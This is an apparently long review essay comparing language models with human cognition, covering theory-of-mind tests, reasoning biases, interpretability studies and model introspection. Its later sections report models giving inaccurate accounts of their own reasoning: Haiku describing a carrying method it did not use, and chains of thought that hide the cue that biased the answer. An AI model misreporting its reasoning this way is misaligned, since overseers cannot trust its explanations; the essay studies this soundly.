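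In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, newer models that write out a chain of thought before answering. They wrote new stories on seven of Ullman's eight principles, with two questions for each. The models got most of the stories right, but all four scored zero on both questions where an object lay on top of a container. On the transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the others scored zero.

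In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude's summary of its reasoning called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, though anyone entering the room would see the flower on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the alteration is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Keller and Eisenmann report that when Pi and colleagues spelled out what the physical details implied, such as that people can see through a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared. So the models may have more trouble with what is visible than with belief. Each alteration had only two questions, though, so the scores are rough, and nobody has given these new stories to people.

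### Using beliefs to win

A strategic game requires a player to act on a prediction, while a story test only requires the model to report what a character believes. In rock-paper-scissors, you might notice that your opponent often plays rock and respond with paper. A more sophisticated opponent will expect paper and play scissors, so you should play rock. Each step adds a level of reasoning about the other player's reasoning.

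Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used this game and a second one, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Altogether, 251 people played against computer opponents, as did various models in 2,099 runs. In the employee game, GPT-5 earned 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from what people earned. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 with an ordinary prompt but 27.8 when it had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. In rock-paper-scissors, where the opponents varied in sophistication, GPT-5 adapted to them and did better than people.

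The researchers also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the sequence of moves. The model that best fitted human play in the employee game was one in which players consider how their own moves will change the opponent's expectations. A total score couldn't have shown this. Scores alone were misleading here too, because Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when it had to make predictions, even though those predictions were worse than chance. How often players switched moves also varied more among people than among the runs of any model, so even a model that matches the human average may not reproduce the variety of human players.

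*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examined whether models can plan and act to give someone a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, the reported differences imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and zero for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only Sonnet 4.5's rate was statistically indistinguishable from people's. Models of similar age scored both above and below people, so it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general have reached human level at this.

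### Biases that come and go

Consider this argument: all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. (Replace "roses" with "dogs" to see why.) People accept arguments like this much more readily when they believe the conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard measured this content effect in *On the Conflict between Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983). Their participants accepted arguments at the following rates:

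| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| The conclusion doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

In *Language Models, like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues report the same effect in models. They tested several models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on three kinds of reasoning problem. The models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logic. They also did better at checking a realistic rule, such as one about who may drink alcohol, than an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers on cards. These shared errors count as evidence that models and people have similar patterns of success and failure. But training on human text would encourage such errors whatever method a model used internally, because that text contains more true sentences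 that fit together than false ones.

Another bias appeared in early models and mostly disappeared in later ones. In *Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave successive OpenAI models problems like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. As the early models got larger, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer. The ChatGPT models mostly gave the right one, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out intermediate steps, so on these problems they were more capable but less human-like than the large models before them.

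GPT-5 shows a similar difference in theory of mind. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed character will look there, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put the probability that the character would look in the remembered location at about 100%, and in the true location at 0%, whether or not the story revealed the true location. Adults in the original 2007 experiment were less certain and showed the bias. GPT-5 would therefore score higher than people on a test of accuracy, but its lack of bias would count against it on a test of similarity to people.

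### What "if" means

Models sometimes differ from people for reasons other than greater accuracy. Suppose Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and he doesn't mow it. Most listeners conclude that Paul got nothing, although Mary didn't say that mowing was the only way to earn the money. Now suppose she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John isn't hungry. Many listeners conclude that the pizza is there anyway. Both sentences have the form "if *p*, then *q*", and in both cases *p* is false. Logic leaves *q* open, but listeners use their knowledge of payments and pizzas to reach opposite conclusions about it.

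*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People gave the expected "no" to sentences like the one about Paul more than 88% of the time, and the expected "yes" to sentences like the one about pizza 57% of the time.

Most models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to strict logic and didn't draw the extra conclusions. Eight more, including Llama 3.3, read every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 therefore gave the expected answer to 97% of the sentences like the one about Paul, but to only 17% of those like the one about pizza. The 97% is higher than people's score, but the 17% shows that Llama 3.3 reached it by a rule that people don't follow.

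The expected answers are the ones the researchers predicted people would give, so a low score doesn't mean a model's logic was bad. A person who had just taken a logic course might answer as GPT-5 did. The prompt asked what was true "based on what Mary says", which may also have encouraged a literal reading. The researchers, who tested the models in October and November 2025, gave no further instructions, so it is unclear whether the models couldn't draw the everyday conclusions or only took the question to be about logic.

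### A comparison across 258 experiments

It is easy to pick single experiments that make models look either very human or very strange. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 258 published experiments on common-sense reasoning into a standard format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Models and people received closely matched instructions and response options. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves when several people contributed to an accident.

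The main measure was *R*², the squared correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer across the items of an experiment. A value of 1 means that one set of averages predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means no predictive power. The researchers estimated the highest score a model could reasonably reach by splitting the human participants in half and comparing the two groups.

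| Type of experiment | Best model, *R*² | People against people, *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

*R*² can overstate how closely a model matches people because it ignores consistent errors. If people's blame ratings for three characters were 20, 50 and 80, a model that answered 30, 60 and 90 would have an *R*² of 1 despite being too harsh every time. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of answers. A model's answers barely varied when the researchers repeated a question, so they asked the models to describe the range of answers people would give. On text, the smallest distance between a model's distribution and the human one was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 between two groups of people.

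Larger models resembled people more closely, but this resemblance improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests. Wu and colleagues considered whether models differ from people because they have become better than people. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73% right and people got 79%, not a significant difference. The model also resembled people more in the experiments where it did better. These results are evidence against that explanation, but they come from few experiments, and greater accuracy clearly did reduce the resemblance in the bat-and-ball problems.

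The researchers also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new human averages matched the old ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so unreliable human data can't explain most of the gap. The match was worst for physical reasoning, but it varied greatly within every topic, sometimes even between experiments from the same article, so the averages don't provide a simple list of which abilities are human-like and which aren't.

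### Training a model to predict people's choices

The models in that comparison had no special training in imitating experimental participants. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model with such training. Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. They then trained a small set of additional weights in Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the choices.

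The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training data. For each choice a person made, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it, so a lower average is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the specific experiments 0.56. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choices people made. Centaur also predicted choices better than the other models when the researchers changed the story around a task (replacing spaceships with magic carpets), added a third option to a task with two, or used a type of reasoning problem missing from the training data.

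However, a model could predict choices well without following the experiment. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* by removing the instructions from several tasks or replacing them with an order to always choose a certain option. People would have behaved very differently under the new instructions, but Centaur kept predicting the choices they had made under the original ones, and on some tasks it still beat the psychologists' models. This suggests that it relied partly on regularities in the sequences of choices.

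Part of this result is harmless, because someone who has chosen the left-hand option nine times running will probably choose it again, and a good predictor should use that fact whether or not it is given the instructions. The tests with new stories and new tasks also show that Centaur didn't just memorize particular experiments. But Centaur failed to behave as a participant would when it ignored an instruction to do something else. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found another such failure in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025), where Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, compared with about seven for people. Centaur is good evidence that human choices contain patterns a language model can learn, but much weaker evidence that it makes choices as people do.

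### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Some failures seem to come directly from training on text. In a simple cipher, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "sun" becomes "fha". Moving each letter another 13 places decodes the message, and this method works equally well whether or not the message is a sensible sentence. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

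Bayes' theorem shows why this is odd:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

In this cipher, each coded message fits exactly one answer. The first factor on the right is therefore zero for every other sentence, and how likely the answer was beforehand shouldn't matter. It affects only a system that decodes unreliably and fills the gaps with what usually comes next. People do something similar when they read over a misprint without noticing it. But a person who works through the cipher letter by letter can decode it even if the sentence makes no sense.

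McCoy and his colleagues expected reasoning models to depend less on likely wording, because developers train them to solve problems step by step. In *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024), they tested OpenAI's o1. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, and writing out steps reduced its dependence on likely wording, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

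### Definitions without use

An exam for people can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme and answer a few well-chosen questions about it can nearly always use it too. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such an exam is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways as people. Otherwise, the model may answer the questions correctly and still fail where no student would.

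Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined. When telling examples from non-examples, the models had an average error score of 0.55, where 0 means no errors and 1 means random guessing. Random guessing gets half of these questions wrong, so the models' error rate was nearly 28%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said the word didn't rhyme.

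People also recite definitions that they can't apply, but failures like GPT-4o's with the rhyme are unusual, because a person who can explain the scheme and recognize the mistake can normally find a word that rhymes. The experiment had no matched group of people doing the same tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Much newer models have also replaced all seven that were tested.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

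In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to zero, and past a certain size the models wrote less reasoning. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude could solve the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11.

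In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the largest towers required more text than the models could produce, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also found that models could write a short program to solve a tower of 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. A follow-up by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models solved very large river crossings once the researchers left out the impossible ones, but still struggled with towers of about eight discs, which need only 255 moves.

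Even this doesn't show that a model lacks the method. If a solver makes each move correctly with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of finishing is

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the solver completes five discs 97% of the time, eight discs 77% of the time and ten discs 36% of the time. At 15 discs, its chance is almost zero, so its accuracy on whole puzzles collapses even though its understanding of the puzzle hasn't changed. Few people would write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a slip either, and the Apple researchers had no human results for comparison. The failure shows that the models were unreliable over long sequences, but not that people would have failed differently.

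### What counts as a fair comparison

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf discuss such errors in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2025) and warn against mistaking a failure of performance for a lack of competence. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Andrew Lampinen examined a case where earlier researchers had trained people on a difficult grammar task but given the models no examples. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a model did better than the people had.

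Millière and Rathkopf also argue that using a different method from people is no reason to dismiss a model's success. They are right that a model can have an ability without using our method, but the difference still counts against the claim that its process is human-like.

Evidence from failures can also go out of date quickly. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, are small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it. People can solve all of them. In March, the best model scored about 0.5%, which seemed to show a basic difference from people. In September, the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the same standard software connecting the model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with different software that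 used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. These results contradict any claim made in March that models can't learn an unfamiliar game. A score can't show that GPT-6 Astra learns the games as a person does, but the earlier failure is no longer evidence that it doesn't.

Several of the other failures are also much weaker evidence by these standards. GPT-4's trouble with faux pas came from how the test asked the question. Many people would also fail to produce the long Tower of Hanoi solutions. People failed half of Ullman's alterations, so the errors GPT-5 and Claude still make on stories with objects in plain sight will be strong evidence only if people get those same stories right.

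The cipher result holds up better, because the researchers compared likely and unlikely sentences under the same conditions. An unfair format would have hurt the model on both, and a person using the pencil method would have no reason to do so much worse on the unlikely ones. GPT-5's greater accuracy at adding numbers whose length is a multiple of three holds up for the same reason. The rigid readings of "if" still show a difference in default behaviour, though a clearer question might change them. CogGym provides the broadest evidence of a difference, since it matched the instructions, included models from 2026 and checked the human results by repeating some of the experiments. GPT-6 Astra was released after the newest model in CogGym, and nobody has yet published a similar comparison that includes it.

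## What happens inside a model while it answers?

Researchers can record every number in a language model's calculation, which no neuroscientist can do for a living brain, but it is hard to work out what the numbers do. Keller and Eisenmann point out that we understand the chips very well and the software defines every matrix multiplication, but we still can't see the procedure behind a model's decisions in the billions of parameters set by training. Test scores can't identify that procedure either, because different procedures can give the same answers.

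### Reading activity, changing it and tracing it

Probing is the weakest of the three main methods. It asks whether someone can read a property from a model's activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a sentence is about the past. They run it on thousands of sentences, save the vector *h* from one layer, and fit a simple formula to some of the results:

$$P(\text{past}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

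The weights *w* and the constant *b* belong to the probe, not to the model. If the formula also works on the remaining sentences, the vector contains information about tense.

Finding information inside a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The information may be a by-product that doesn't affect the model's answers. An elaborate probe may also work out the information itself, for example by inferring a sentence's tense from its individual words. Researchers can partly guard against this by trying the same probe on an untrained network.

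A causal intervention tests for use. Researchers change the activity and see whether the output changes as they predicted. In the simplest version, they add or subtract a multiple of a vector *v* that seems to stand for the property:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If subtracting the "past" vector makes the model continue in the present tense and changes little else, the model was probably using that vector. But a large enough α can disturb a network in ways that don't show how it normally works. Lindsey and colleagues had to apply six times the normal strength to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms instead of opposites.

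Circuit tracing is a method for recovering the whole chain of steps a model takes to reach an answer. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for part of Haiku. It has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a rhyme. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the features affected one another, discarded the weak links, grouped similar features by hand and drew a diagram of the result. The diagram describes the replacement rather than Haiku itself, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on Haiku. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, and in one French example the diagram missed a crucial link that ran through attention.

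### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of moves, and the model learned to predict the next one. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% on games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of the training data.

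The researchers then tested whether the network represented the board. They trained a probe with a hidden layer to predict, from the network's activations, whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong for about 2% of squares, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. Simpler probes were wrong for about 20%, so the more complex probe might have computed part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network.

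Interventions largely removed this doubt. The researchers altered the model's internal activity until the probe indicated that a disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, which the model could not have recalled from its training data.

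Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that a simple probe does work, with over 99% accuracy, if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. These categories make sense for a model that predicts both players' moves in turn. A probe can therefore fail because the researchers chose the wrong categories, even when the information is in the model and easy to read.

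Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that learning to predict sequences can teach a model only which items tend to follow which. But it is a small model trained on a game with strict rules, and other models have learned less accurate pictures of their subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave valid turns, but the map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist. The models also became much less reliable when the researchers forced them to take detours.

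### Intermediate steps and planned rhymes

When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it used a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct route ran alongside it. The correct answer alone would not have revealed the two steps, because the model could have memorized the link between the two cities.

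Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), from the same company, ran a broader test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used 50 two-step prompts, such as one about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer for 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also took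 effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first. Where swaps failed, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the swap may have missed part of the concept's representation.

Haiku seems to plan rhymes before it writes a line, which also went against what Lindsey and colleagues expected. They had thought it would choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. When they gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there changed the ending and some of the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the planted word 70% of the time.

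A model that produces one token at a time can prepare for a token several words ahead. But the researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the features don't capture every plan.

Some of these representations also work across languages. Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language.

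### Adding 36 and 59

The addition example shows that a model can reach a correct answer by an unfamiliar process. Lindsey and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Some features responded to a range of numbers and others to particular last digits. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the first kind make up the path that gives a rough estimate of 92, and the second kind make up the path that gives the last digit, 5.

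A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to determine the sum, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. In the school method, the carried 1 turns eight tens into nine. Here the estimate determines the number of tens, so nothing needs to be carried.

Even a wrong answer might not show which method was used. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, but the two-path method would also give 85 if its estimate were about ten too low. Many wrong answers might distinguish the methods, because forgetting to carry always makes the sum too small, while an estimate can be too high or too low.

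The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in other kinds of text as well as in written sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when a period of about 39 minutes would end. Another was a citation for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The model apparently got the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

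Other networks have learned other methods. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a network that Nanda and colleagues had trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network turned the numbers into rotations. With ten positions on the circle, each step is 36 degrees, so 5 + 7 becomes 180 + 252 = 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, or position 2. In the calendar experiment, Llama-3.1-8B used yet another method, ordinary addition followed by conversion into a month. A finding about how one model adds therefore doesn't necessarily apply to others.

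How human the process looks also depends on the level of detail. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and looked inside it for the intermediate results. They found 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. A person would go through the same results in the same order. If Opus does each calculation as Haiku does, it follows a human-like order of steps but doesn't carry out each step as a person would.

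Critics question whether such explanations are unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied networks small enough to search thoroughly. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms could pass the usual causal tests on the same network. An intervention that works as predicted therefore supports the two-path explanation of Haiku's sum but doesn't rule out all others.

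### Keeping track of who believes what

The false-belief stories do not show how a model arrives at its answer about a character's belief. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, investigates this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with public weights. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to answer what Bob believes the bottle contains.

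While reading the story, the model marks Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink, and it stores these marks together at the word "beer". When it reads the question about Bob and the bottle, it creates matching marks. Attention uses them to find which drink goes with Bob and the bottle, and a further step back through the text retrieves the word "beer". If the story includes a statement that one character can see what the other is doing, the model creates another mark, which it uses to add the observed character's information to the observer's beliefs.

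The researchers tested each step by copying the model's internal activity from one story into another and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. Their results are evidence that the model stores who did what and uses that information to answer questions about beliefs, rather than only picking the drink most associated with the bottle.

The stories were short, followed a template, and made it explicit who could see whom. In the altered stories that newer models still fail, the reader has to work out from the scene that a flower on a suitcase is in plain view. A model could have this whole mechanism and still get those stories wrong. The mechanism also doesn't show that people track beliefs in the same way, since nobody has an equally detailed account of how people do it.

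### Something like a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988, the brain contains many specialized processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Some recognize faces, while others keep the body upright. A small part of the information they process enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

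Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude. They began with activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change at position *t* would affect the final layer at that position and every later position *t′*, then averaged the effects over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

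Multiplying a layer's activity by this matrix and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens and refer to the part of the activity it picks out as the J-space. Averaging over many texts is meant to find concepts the model could put into words, not just the word it is about to produce.

Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

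This method only reads the model's activity, so the researchers also changed that activity. They gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
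| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model was naming the language, answering questions that depended on it, continuing the passage or looking for a change of language. The last two tasks didn't depend on the model's representation of the language, so a probe that successfully read it would have been misleading about how the model did them.

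The contrast was even clearer for line length, which the model needs to track to know where to start a new line. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but it has a large effect on reasoning. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the model's representation of the unspoken step into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part produced the predicted answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest produced it 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept that swap from affecting the J-space.

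The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. The model could still judge whether a text was positive and find answers in a passage, but at the heaviest setting its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, apparently because it could keep results in the written text instead of in the J-space.

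The evidence that the whole network can use these representations is weaker. If "France" is available throughout the network, swapping it for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did in the researchers' example. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked only 76 times, or 101 times when its strength was doubled. It worked best with countries and badly with numbers.

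Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude reproduces everything in the theory, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Anthropic also published outside comments on how well the comparison holds (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the finding a landmark, but they want fuller evidence that information enters the J-space all at once or not at all, as it does in the human workspace. About 25 words can be active in the J-space at once, compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, although many of the words belong to the same idea.

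In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long raise a more basic problem. In the theory, the workspace connects separate specialized processors, and nobody has shown that a language model has such processors. Without them, it isn't clear what it would mean to make information available to the whole system. Butlin and colleagues consider the case for a workspace inconclusive. The interventions still support the narrower claim that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, while others are used only in routine processing.

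The lens works only for concepts that a single token can name, and the researchers who built it can't make sense of some of its lists. Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on another. This work helps check the method, but it doesn't verify the results for Claude.

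### Asking the model

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues repeated their analysis on this conversation and found that the same two paths had produced the 95, so the question hadn't led the model to use the school method. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add separately. Haiku's explanation therefore reflects how people describe addition. GPT-5's partly wrong account of how it recognized AI-written answers may have a similar cause.

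To test whether a model can ever report its own internal states, a researcher needs to know what a correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore planted the states himself. For example, he took the difference between a model's internal activity on text in capitals and its activity on ordinary text, then added that difference while the model was doing something else. He told the model that he might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a planted thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had planted nothing.

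In the successful trials, the model said it had noticed something before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. But the model succeeded in only 20% of trials even under the best conditions, and a model can detect an unusual disturbance without having much insight into its ordinary processing. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami, Jain and Sinha found the same 20% rate in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. That model's performance collapsed when they changed the wording or asked it to choose the concept from a list.

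In a variant, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including the claim that it had detected a thought. When they had planted a concept in the J-space, the model usually named it. This tests whether a model can name a planted concept, not whether it would have noticed one unprompted. When they had planted nothing, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", so it will also name a thought that nobody planted. Even that answer had an internal source, since "elephant" was already prominent in the J-space before the model began to reply.

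In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. So the model's answer depended partly on its internal activity.

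People do this too. Dehaene and Naccache mention experiments on "choice blindness". In the best-known one, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by considering what would plausibly cause it, not by observing what did. Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's answer in much the same way.

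A false explanation is therefore not evidence that a model's mind is unlike ours. But Dehaene and Naccache note that people can report slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well. Someone who has just carried a 1 on paper can usually say so, though they can't say how they remembered that 6 + 9 is 15. Haiku, however, described a slow, step-by-step method it hadn't used.

### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

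A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more likely to be accurate than the explanation Haiku gave afterwards. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested the accuracy of chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude several solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A, followed by a new question. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned what had biased the model.

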